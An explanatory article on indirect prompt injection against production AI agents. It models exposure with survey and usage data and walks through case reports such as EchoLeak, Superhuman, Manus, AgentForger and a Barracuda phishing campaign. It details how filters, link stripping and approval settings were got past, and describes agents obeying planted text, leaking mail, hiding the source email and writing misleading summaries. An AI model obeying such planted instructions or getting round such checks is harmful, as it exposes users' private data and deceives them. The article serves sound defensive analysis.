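# AI agents in production and their growing exposure to prompt injection

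## What production agents are and how injection reaches them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can send messages, edit files, run programs or buy things as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to sort support tickets, draft email replies and review software changes. Much of what an agent reads in these jobs is outside text, meaning content from someone other than its operator or user. Some outsiders may want the agent to do things its owner would never ask for. Indirect prompt injection, or "injection" for short, means placing instructions in outside text so that an agent that reads it will carry them out.

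Researchers described the attack in early 2023, when most agents were still prototypes. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on adopting agents, which described them as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments" (CISA, 2026). This is an impression, not based on a count. If it is right, far more strangers can now write text that software with real permissions will read and perhaps act on. It is harder to tell whether successful attacks have become more frequent as a result, because that depends on several quantities that can move in different directions.

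### From a model to a production agent

A language model by itself only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in ordinary software that gives the model a list of tools and checks its output for a request to use one. When the software finds a request, it runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and has the model continue. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer instead of another request. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, attended a conference held by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where speakers used the word "agents" without defining it until the company's Hannah Moran described them as "models using tools in a loop". Willison found that definition acceptable.

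Stricter definitions exist. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, asks for a system that perceives its environment, keeps state across turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or other agents. Anthropic, in advice to developers, keeps the word for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" where code fixes the path in advance. For security this matters less than one might think. A fixed path limits what an attacker can redirect, but a program that always reads a stranger's message and always sends a reply still has a way in and a way out. (An "agentic workflow" on a code host is a narrower thing: an automated repository job, such as labelling issues or reviewing code, in which an agent performs a step.)

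An agent reaches a mailbox, a ticket system or a code host through a connector. Developers used to write connectors one at a time, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gave this as the reason for a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024. About a year later, it donated the protocol to an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). The owner of a service runs an MCP "server" that exposes data and functions, and the agent's application connects to it as a "client".

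A tool call under MCP is a short structured message. The example in Model Context Protocol's (2026) post on the current version contains the method (call a tool), the tool's name (search), the arguments (a query for "otters") and the client's name and version. No field in the example records whose words led the model to make the call.

The standard makes connectors easy to add. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the company's directory has over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day. It also describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connector once for the whole organization, whose members then get access when they first log in. The person using an agent may therefore never have decided which services it can reach.

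A production agent is an agent in regular use on real data with real permissions. A support agent in production reads tickets from anyone who finds the contact form, not just samples made up by staff for a demonstration. It holds credentials that open customer records, where a demonstration would use a test account. It may also run unattended, and safeguards that rely on a human then lose much of their value. For example, the current version of MCP lets a tool pause and ask the user to confirm, and the database company Supabase wants this for queries that would delete data, but somebody has to be there to answer. Rare events are also more likely to turn up in production, because a busy support desk runs its agent thousands of times a month and a demonstration runs only a few dozen times in total. Many agents in regular use have only some of these traits. A coding assistant whose owner approves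 every command has credentials and reads outside text, but it does not run unattended.

### One support ticket, from arrival to action

Take an invented online shop whose agent answers support tickets. It can look up orders, issue small refunds and send replies.

1. A stranger fills in the contact form. The ticket complains about a broken kettle. Below the complaint sits a paragraph addressed to the AI system, asking it to include another customer's order details in its answer.
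2. The new ticket triggers a run. No employee has read it.
3. The shop's software assembles the model's input: the shop's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, and the text of the ticket. All of it becomes one sequence of tokens.
4. The model continues the sequence. It may draft a polite reply about the kettle and ignore the rest. Or it may produce a request to look up the other customer's order.
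5. If it makes that request, ordinary software executes it with the shop's credentials. The order database checks the credentials, which are valid, and returns the record.
6. The software appends the record to the same sequence and the model continues, now with private data in front of it.
7. The model writes a reply that contains the record, and the software sends it to the address on the ticket, which belongs to the stranger.

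Instructions and data merge at step 3, where the shop's rules and the stranger's complaint, previously in separate files with different owners, become adjacent parts of one text. This happens again at step 6, because a tool's result can also contain outside text, such as the notes field of an old order.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that engineers cannot fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. The remedy is to send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such remedy, he argues, because inside the model there is no category of "data" or "instruction", only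 the next token. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may follow that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

Developers can mark which part of the input is data, and they can train models to give priority to the operator's instructions. David C grants that such measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. The model will tend, sometimes strongly, to follow the operator, but it may still fail to do so on an unlucky wording or run. Because models do not produce identical output every time, the same malicious ticket can fail one day and succeed the next.

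### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types into the chat window to try to make the model drop its restrictions or reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the agent directly. He leaves text where the agent will find it while working for someone else, who is usually the victim.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) classifies the ways planted text can reach a system. An attacker can put the text on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a system to retrieve it, or send it, most obviously by email. The attacker can also trick a user into pasting it, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

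The experiments in this well-known paper were modest. The team built a chat application on OpenAI models, with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a memory, and fed it prepared content without connecting it to any real system. In one test, the agent read an email containing a planted instruction, looked up the address book and forwarded the message to the contacts, which is how a computer worm spreads. In another, the agent saved the instruction to its memory and, after a reset, picked it up again when the user asked about the last conversation. The team also tested Bing Chat, a live product, by hiding instructions in web pages stored on their own machine. Bing's filter blocked some prompts when a user typed them but let them through when they were inside a page. Results were weaker with the code assistant GitHub Copilot, and the effect shrank considerably when the planted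 text was part of a larger program.

None of this yields a rate. Greshake and colleagues showed that the path exists, in 2023, on models that are long out of date.

Work of this sort is a proof of concept, in which researchers show that an attack can succeed. An observed attempt is a case found in the wild whose effect is unknown. Confirmed harm means that the attack damaged a real victim. News coverage often fails to distinguish the three. A planted instruction is also different from a successful injection, because the term covers any text addressed to an AI system in public or received content, whether or not an agent obeyed it.

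Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, but that many people now take it to mean jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into saying something embarrassing. Developers who make that mistake tend to ignore the problem because they see an embarrassing chatbot as the model vendor's concern. But a business that deploys an agent, such as the shop in the broken kettle example, has to deal with prompt injection itself.

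### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers had a name for the shop's problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler (the program that translates source code) had permission to write in its own home directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

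A confused deputy is a program with authority that someone without that authority manages to misuse. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to keep them apart. He also noted that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The same can happen to an agent that has summarized tickets harmlessly for months once an administrator connects it to the order database.

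Hardy's solution was to tie each request to a specific grant of authority, so that a file name from a user could open only what that user was entitled to open. David C thinks the analogy holds only up to this point. A classical confused deputy can be fixed, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it isn't reliably possible to tell whether its requests came from the company's text or the stranger's. A company can still limit the authority the agent starts the run with.

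### Three ingredients of data theft

According to Willison, the confusion becomes dangerous when an agent has access to private data, exposure to outside text, and a way to send data out, because it can then leak the private data. The shop's agent meets all three conditions, since it has access to the order database, reads the ticket, and writes the reply.

People overlook the exit. An agent that cannot send email may still load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click, and either can carry stolen text to whoever controls that address. Willison lists over a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks between 2023 and 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the exit. That works for a single product, but less well when users combine connectors, because the private data may come through one, the outside text through another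 and the exit through a third, with no vendor responsible for the combination. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging such combinations. One connector can be enough, though, and he points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's official connector had all three ingredients.

The test covers only data theft, so a missing ingredient is reassuring only about theft. An agent that can't send data out can still delete a file or refund the wrong order. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked simulated agents. One of the attack scenarios didn't require sending data out. A planted instruction in a marketing email had the agent mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user would have missed the deadline.

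### The exposure chain

For an injection to succeed, several things must happen in the same run, and their product gives the number of successes to expect:

Expected successes = runs × share that read outside text × share of that text with a planted instruction × chance that the model obeys × chance that permissions let the action through

Each factor is a share of what remains after the previous one, so the factors don't need to be independent to be multiplied. The calculation assumes that the agent reads one piece of outside text per run. If an agent opens fifty web pages in a run, the third factor must be the share of runs in which at least one page carries a planted instruction.

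The values below are illustrative. They describe an imaginary support desk and come from no measurement.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 10,000 tickets | Surveys and usage data |
| Share that read outside text | 1 (customers write every ticket) | Case reports on how companies connect agents |
| Share of that text with a planted instruction | 1 in 10,000 | Searches of web pages and repositories |
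| Chance that the model obeys | 2% | Controlled tests |
| Chance that permissions let the action through | 50% | Case reports and analysis of configurations |

The product is 10,000 × 1 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 successful injections a month, or one in a little over eight years. A single company with these numbers would probably see nothing for years and conclude that the problem was imaginary, but a thousand such companies would together suffer about ten successful injections a month.

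Exposure is how often agents read outside text while holding permissions that an attacker could use. In the chain, it corresponds to the number of runs, the share that read outside text, and the permissions. Moving agents into production directly affects all three. The number of successful injections also depends on how much of the text contains planted instructions and how likely agents are to obey them. The first depends on how much attackers care, and the second mostly on the model. Exposure can therefore grow tenfold while successful injections stay flat, if models become ten times harder to fool over the same period.

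Tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under the test's conditions. In the competition, it ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, in a set-up that Dziemian and colleagues describe as more favorable to the attacker than real life. This rate can inform the fourth factor but cannot replace the whole chain, because every test attempt contains a planted instruction by design.

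### A determined attacker

The figure of 1 in 10,000 assumes that planted instructions are rare. If one person who wants this shop's customer data sends 200 tickets in a month, each with a planted instruction, the same 2% and 50% give each ticket a 1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^200, about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. The attacker has raised only the frequency of planted instructions, by filling in a form 200 times, and the agent is unchanged.

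A better model helps less than one would hope. If each ticket has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 tickets succeeds is about 18%, but sending 2,000 tickets brings it back to 86%. When the chance per try is small, the overall risk depends roughly on that chance multiplied by the number of tries, and a script can easily submit the form many times.

The 87% figure assumes that the tries are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that. For example, "half permitted" could mean that each attempted action has an even chance of getting through. More plausibly, it means that half of all shops have configured their agent to allow the action and the other half never allow it. In that case, an attacker who picks a shop at random has a 98% chance of getting the model to obey at least once in 200 tickets, but only a 50% chance that the shop's agent is allowed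 to take the action, so the overall chance of success is about 49%.

Wording has a similar effect. If one wording in ten works on a tenth of its tries and the others never work, the average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who sends a single wording 200 times then has about a 10% chance of succeeding, because there is a 90% chance that he chose a wording that never works. If he sends 200 different wordings, his chance is again about 87%.

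Attempts also depend on one another because people react to earlier tries. An attacker can learn from the replies and improve. The shop can learn too, and David C points out that attackers will probably have to hone their text, so a company that watches for failed tool calls may catch them before they get it right. In the competition data, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, which is what a constant chance per try would produce. But those data pool 464 participants, of whom a few skilled ones had an outsized influence, and some attack strategies carried over from one model to another. A skilled attacker using wording that already worked elsewhere does not have the same odds as the average participant. A stranger using a contact form also lacks the full conversation so far, the exact target action and the immediate feedback that the contestants had. The 87% is best treated as a calculation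 for an idealized case, and the true figure for a given shop could be higher or lower.

### Why a pilot has almost no exposure

Before launch, the shop would have run a pilot. If staff wrote the test tickets, the share of runs that read outside text was almost zero, though an employee may have pasted in a real customer's email or let the agent open a web page. The product of the factors was therefore almost zero too, however susceptible the model was to injection and however broad its permissions were.

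A pilot on old tickets from real customers is not much better. The customers wrote them before there was an agent to address, and they can't try again with better wording. Even a pilot on live tickets covers too few. If 1 ticket in 10,000 carries a planted instruction, a 500-ticket pilot has about a 5% chance of including any.

So a clean pilot is little evidence of how likely the model is to obey injected instructions, or how likely its permissions are to allow the resulting action. To estimate those probabilities, testers have to plant instructions in the test tickets and see what the agent does.

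## Surveys and usage data: how far agents have moved into production

Exposure to prompt injection depends first on how many times agents run. Company surveys indicate this indirectly, by asking people whether their employer uses agents and how widely. The consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed companies about AI for nearly a decade, and its last two surveys include figures on agents.

### Growth at large firms

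*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) draws on an online survey that collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. It weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP. Among respondents from firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller firms stayed at 22%.

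At large firms, the share that had agents only in experiments or pilots fell from 43% to 33% over the same year, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. This suggests that most of the change came from companies moving from trials to wider use, with few adopting agents for the first time. The shares at smaller firms changed little.

McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it benefits if executives think their competitors are ahead. But its report also includes results that could make that advice harder to sell. Only 37% of respondents credit AI with any effect on their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before, and a fifth say running costs have limited their use of it.

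The sample is a bigger concern. Tinkoff and colleagues do not explain how they recruited participants. Of the 1,490 who said how AI affects their own work, 654 hold C-level posts (such as chief executive or chief financial officer) and another 424 are executives or senior managers. They should know whether their company has an agent program, but are less likely to know which customer records a support agent's credentials give it access to, or whether an engineer has connected a coding agent to the repository.

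### Whether the two years are comparable

The previous edition, *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), reported that 23% of respondents' organizations were scaling agents somewhere and another 39% had begun experimenting. The 23% covers firms of every size, so it isn't directly comparable with the new 40%, which covers only large firms. About 36% of the 2026 respondents work for large firms. Weighting the 40% for large firms and the 22% for smaller ones accordingly gives roughly 28% for all firms. The same calculation for 2025 gives between 23% and 24%, close to the published figure, so the method seems sound. By this estimate, the share of all firms scaling agents rose by about five percentage points.

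The 2026 report also has a stricter measure. About two in ten respondents say they have reached the scaling phase with agents across their organization, as opposed to in one or more functions. This figure is not comparable with last year's 23%, which used the broader measure, so the difference does not show that companies are giving up on agents.

The 2025 and 2026 questions define agents in nearly the same words. In 2025, Singla and colleagues described them as systems based on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that can act in the real world, "planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". The 2026 question adds "autonomously", which should have lowered the count if respondents noticed it. But a definition in a questionnaire has limited influence on how people answer, and what they understand by "agent" may have shifted during the year.

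In both years, McKinsey asked about agents in each function, but put the question only to people whose organization regularly uses AI in that function. It then converted the answers to shares of the whole sample. Tinkoff and colleagues consider the two samples similar enough to compare. They also found the same pattern among the 552 people who took part both times as in the full sample, which makes it less likely that the changes only reflect who answered. But they report this in a footnote to their results on jobs and give no separate agent figures for the 552.

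The thirteen-point rise at large firms is unlikely to be due to chance alone. For a simple random sample of 595, the number of respondents from such firms in 2026, the margin of error would be about four points either side of the 40%. The weighting widens that somewhat, and the sample was probably not random, but the rise is large enough that real growth is still the best reading. The numbers give no reason to think there was growth at smaller firms.

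### Which departments use them

Agents are most common in IT, where 12% of all respondents report scaling them, followed by knowledge management (11%) and software engineering (10%). Service operations and product development are at 9% each, and manufacturing is last at 3%. A year earlier, no function was above 10%. These shares are much lower than the company-wide ones because companies start with different functions, and most of those scaling agents in 2025 did so in only one or two. The shares also vary widely by industry. In technology companies, 24% of respondents already reported scaled use in software engineering in 2025, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*.

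McKinsey did not ask how much of the text agents read comes from outside the company, so this has to be guessed from the department that uses them. Singla and colleagues name service-desk management as a typical use in IT and "deep research" as one in knowledge management. An internal service desk mostly handles requests from employees, though an employee may well forward a stranger's email to it. A research agent can spend its whole run on web pages written by strangers. An agent that answers customers, like the one in the broken kettle example, reads almost only outside text.

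McKinsey asked separately about coding agents, and about two in ten respondents say their organization is scaling them (31% at large firms). Thirty-two percent say their organization decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with such tools. If so, businesses are probably running code that agents helped write, but their answers don't show how much freedom the agents had while writing it. Configuration files are more direct evidence than executives' answers. Researchers have collected 13,392 agentic workflows from GitHub, which the section on repositories and build pipelines covers.

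### Volume of use

A survey like McKinsey's counts each company once, no matter how often it runs its agents. A firm that was scaling agents in 2025 and runs them ten times as often in 2026 would be counted the same way in both editions. Because exposure to prompt injection depends on the number of runs, the survey could miss most of the growth in exposure.

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) measures usage through traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. Agents now account for 80% of the tokens there, about 131 trillion a week. Their traffic overtook that of human users in early February 2026 and has since grown 37-fold, while human traffic has grown fivefold. Menlo Ventures is a venture capital firm that has invested in both OpenRouter and Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in showing this growth. It acknowledges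 that OpenRouter is only one channel.

The 37-fold rise in tokens can't go into the first factor of the chain unadjusted, because it doesn't mean 37 times as many runs. At each step of a run, the software typically sends the model everything so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 20 steps sends 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, and a run of 120 steps sends 7.26 million, about 35 times as many. If OpenRouter counts input tokens as well as output tokens, runs six times as long could produce nearly the whole increase with no extra runs. This is an extreme case, and presumably the number of runs has grown too. Longer runs also matter for security, because an agent that takes 120 steps has more chances to open a page or file containing a planted instruction.

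The traffic data also don't separate production agents from a developer's weekend experiment. Spending is a slightly better guide to production use, since companies don't usually pay large bills for demonstrations. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on AI coding products reached $34 billion in 2026. The AI labs' own coding agents went from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, and the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. Total spending therefore rose nearly eightfold, in a year when McKinsey's share of large firms scaling agents rose by half. Prices, the mix of models and the length of tasks all affect spending, so it doesn't measure the number of runs either, but an increase that large is hard to explain without much more use. Most likely, use has grown much faster inside companies that already had agents than it has spread to new ones.

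Another possible measure of adoption is the size of Anthropic's directory of MCP servers, which suggests that connecting an agent to outside services has become ordinary. The company's figures are a snapshot from 2026, so they can't show growth. The listed servers also differ widely in what they can do, since one may only look up train times while another can send email from the user's account.

### Consumers and their mailboxes

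People also connect agents to their private accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes figures on which services consumers have opened to agents. The figures come from the 2026 edition of a separate consumer survey by Menlo Ventures, which the article calls only "Menlo". Email comes first at 36%, followed by web browsers (33%), messaging apps (31%), cloud storage (29%), calendars (27%), health apps (23%) and financial accounts (20%).

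TechRadar's article doesn't specify which group the 36% is a share of, or describe the sample. For the previous edition, *2025: The State of Consumer AI*, Carolan, Martin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,031 US adults with the polling company Morning Consult, weighted to be nationally representative. They found that 61% had used AI in the past six months. The 2026 sample may have been different.

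The 36% is most likely a share of the people who have tried agents. According to a heading in the 2026 consumer report, which Menlo Ventures links to from its enterprise report, four in ten AI users have tried one. If the 36% were a share of all AI users, nine in ten of those who had tried an agent would have given one access to their email, which is hard to believe. A share of all adults would be at least as implausible. On that basis, about 14% of AI users have given an agent access to their email (0.36 × 0.40). Since 61% of US adults used AI in 2025, that is about 9% of US adults, or a little more if AI use has grown since.

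Even 9% may overstate regular use. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a Channel V Media survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of US adults used agentic AI at all. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because trying an agent once is different from using one. If 36% of that 8% have connected their email, the share of US adults who have done so falls to about 3%. The surveys may well define agents differently, so this is only a rough range. But even 3% of US adults is around eight million people, and anyone who knows their email addresses can send them outside text.

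Access can also mean different things. An agent that can only read and label messages is less useful to an attacker than one that can also send them. Some of the 36% may have connected a mailbox for brief use and then forgotten about it, leaving an agent that has permission but may never run.

### What "scaling" leaves open

McKinsey's categories do not match production use as defined earlier. In the 2025 edition, Singla and colleagues defined "scaling" agents as expanding their deployment and adoption within at least one function. "Piloting", in their question about AI in general, meant implementing a first use case in the business. Such a pilot may already have a live mailbox and working credentials, so some production agents probably fall in the piloting group. The scaling group can also include companies whose agent serves thousands of employees but reads only the staff handbook.

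It is just as unclear whether a person approves the agent's actions. Tinkoff and colleagues asked whether companies had determined when a model's output needs human validation, but their example was checking accuracy. An employee who checks a drafted reply for mistakes might catch another customer's order details in it, but would be too late to prevent an order lookup or refund that the agent had already carried out. They also asked which risks companies were working to reduce. The companies that profit most from AI, about 6% of the sample, were much more likely than others to choose "unauthorized or unintended action." They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most functions. So some of the heaviest users say they are working on the problem, though the survey did not test whether their measures would stop an injection.

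Because of these gaps, McKinsey's data can't show whether the share of large firms exposed to prompt injection rose between 2025 and 2026. The share of large firms scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%. Suppose that in 2025 half of those firms gave their agents both access to outside text and permissions an attacker could use. That would have been 13.5% of all large firms. If the proportion was still half in 2026, the exposed share would have risen to 20%. If companies had become more careful and the proportion had fallen to about a third, the exposed share would still have been about 13.5%.

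## Case reports: email assistants

The surveys don't establish how many agents are exposed to injection, but an email assistant is exposed almost by definition. Anyone who knows or guesses an address can put text into the mailbox without approval, and the same mailbox holds contracts, payslips and private letters. The assistant searches the mailbox for whatever seems relevant to its owner's question, so it may read a suspicious message that the owner was careful not to open.

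A mailbox contains two of the three things an attacker needs to steal data: private information and text written by outsiders. The third is a way to send the data out. In the best-documented case, researchers got data out even though the assistant could not send email.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their mail, files and Teams chats. The group made the flaw public on 11 June 2025 under the name EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account.

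The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft used to keep injections from reaching the model. The researchers got past it by phrasing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult to detect, which seems right, since ordinary business mail is full of requests.

The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. Before the model answers, Copilot's software searches the employee's data for related passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Such software commonly turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would match only a few questions, so the researchers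 sent a long one that the software would split into many passages. Each passage had a heading on a routine subject, such as onboarding or leave, followed by the same instructions. A question about leave could then bring the stranger's text into the model's input alongside the company's own documents.

Microsoft had no effective barrier at this step. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, classifies this as a breach of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Ravia does not know how Copilot's retrieval works internally. He reports that the email came up for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

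Next, the instructions had the model take the most sensitive item in its input and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot removes outside links from its answers before the employee sees them, but the filter caught only the most common link format in Markdown, the text format Copilot uses for its answers. Markdown also allows the address to be written separately from the link text, and links of that kind got through. The email also contained an instruction that nobody should mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out when naming its sources.

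At this stage the employee still had to click. The researchers removed the click by having the model produce an image, which a browser loads automatically. Another safeguard allowed the Copilot page to load images only from listed domains. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were. One, part of SharePoint, would fetch an outside address, but only after the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

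Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot something that brought the email up. Someone who uses Copilot every day could easily do that.

Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips the second kind of link and embedded images from outside content, and that there are reports of an option to keep outside messages out of some contexts. Microsoft's description of the flaw, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, is a single sentence about "command injection" and doesn't explain the repair.

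According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of none either. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* also reports no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak is therefore a proof of concept, but it was demonstrated on a live product with its safeguards on, which makes it much stronger evidence than the 2023 experiments on a home-made chat application. Reddy and Gujral's timeline records no exploitation in the wild either. However, they call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and write that someone had "weaponized" prompt injection, which readers could easily take to mean that criminals had stolen data.

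*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison) describes a leak similar to Microsoft's in another email assistant, Superhuman. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, text in one untrusted email made the assistant submit content from dozens of others, some of it financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. This was possible because the assistant's page allowed images from a Google domain, and forms on that domain store data sent in the URL. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Willison mentions no real victim, so this is also a proof of concept.

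### Manus and a warning that came too late

Copilot leaked data through the way its answers appeared on screen. An agent that can write and run programs gives an attacker more options. Manus is such an agent, and in 2026 security researchers at Salt Labs tested its connection to Gmail.

Salt Labs' first email contained a hidden instruction, which Manus identified as malicious and reported to the user. But TechRadar quotes Salt Labs as saying that Manus had been trying to follow the instruction, and that a security mechanism interrupted it only because the action looked dangerous. If so, Manus might follow an instruction that didn't look dangerous.

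The researchers then tried disguising the content in several ways. In some attempts, they encoded it in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, for the agent to decode with a Python program. The attempt that finally worked used an obscure way of writing JavaScript with only a handful of different characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and in doing so ran it as a program on the server. It warned the user after the code had run.

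The program was a harmless statement whose known output confirmed that it had run. This is also a proof of concept, and the researchers did not show that an attacker could then read the user's mail or keep access to the server. Running a stranger's code is a serious failure even without that. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program, and the attack no longer works.

Manus had been open to injection before. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a 2025 demonstration in which planted text made the agent open its internal code editor to the internet and pass on the address and password. Injected text could reach Manus through channels other than email. In both demonstrations, the agent used powerful tools before anyone had approved their use.

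### AgentForger, where the attacker wrote the agent's instructions

In the cases described so far, outside text diverted the victim's own assistant. On 23 July 2026 the security company Zenity published an attack that created a new agent for the attacker inside the victim's account. The attack used OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which employees build by describing what they want in a chat. These agents can connect to Outlook, Slack, Google Drive and similar services and run on a schedule.

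ChatGPT's page for building agents accepted an opening request as part of its web address. Zenity Labs, Zenity's research team, discovered that the page submitted this request immediately, without waiting for the user to check it. An attacker could therefore write the request and send it to a victim as a link to the genuine ChatGPT site. The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents, and have at least one service already connected. After one click on the link, the builder created the agent, attached the connected services, and published it.

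Outlook actions that change something, such as sending mail, normally require the user's approval. The attacker asked the builder to change this setting to "Never ask", and it did. The builder then started the agent in preview mode, which acts on the real accounts despite its name. Twelve hourly schedules, set five minutes apart, had the agent check the victim's inbox 288 times a day for messages from the attacker. The agent followed the instructions in those messages and emailed the results back.

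The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes how the researchers used the agent to map the company's staff and projects, find a board presentation that mentioned planned layoffs, and email out a database password from Slack. The agent also wrote to colleagues from the victim's Teams account and asked them to log in on a page the attacker controlled.

AgentForger differs from injection through received text, even though its orders arrive by email. The invented shop's agent had legitimate instructions from the shop, and the planted paragraph in the kettle ticket competed with them. The forged agent had no such conflict, because the attacker's text arrived as the user's own request and made it the agent's official task to read and obey the attacker's mail. A model that never followed instructions in outside text against its operator's wishes might still have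 done all of this, because the attacker had taken the operator's place.

The flaw was a form of cross-site request forgery, a web attack much older than language models, in which a link makes the victim's browser do something on a site where the victim is logged in. OpenAI could therefore fix it with ordinary software. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the address that carried the request. More generally, an approval step protects little if the same text can both trigger an action and turn off the approval.

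Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) claims that any organization using Workspace Agents with connected services was exposed until the fix. That may be true, but the paper doesn't say how many organizations this included, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* notes that the feature was off by default at launch for Enterprise customers. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that nobody had detected any abuse. AgentForger is also a proof of concept, and strictly speaking it is related to prompt injection rather than an example of it.

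### Hidden instructions in real phishing emails

On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign designed to deceive both recipients and their AI assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters based on sender reputation. It targeted the recipient with a password-protected attachment, giving the password in the message, and the assistant with a hidden instruction that could make it present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

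This attack requires less than EchoLeak, since the attacker doesn't need to get data out through the assistant. A misleading summary is enough if the user acts on it.

There is some evidence that the trick can work. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* reports on tests by the security company Permiso in which text in an email altered the summary that Microsoft's Copilot produced. Permiso tested three Copilot interfaces in Outlook and Teams. According to Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026), the Teams interface was the most susceptible, and Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the instructions. Permiso's result is a proof of concept, so it doesn't show that the instructions in Barracuda's sample would have worked on any particular assistant.

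The campaign Barracuda reported is an observed attempt, and the company did not say how widespread it was. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI to add a false priority action changing a supplier's payment details. If an employee made a payment based on that action, the case would count as confirmed harm, but Barracuda reported no such payment.

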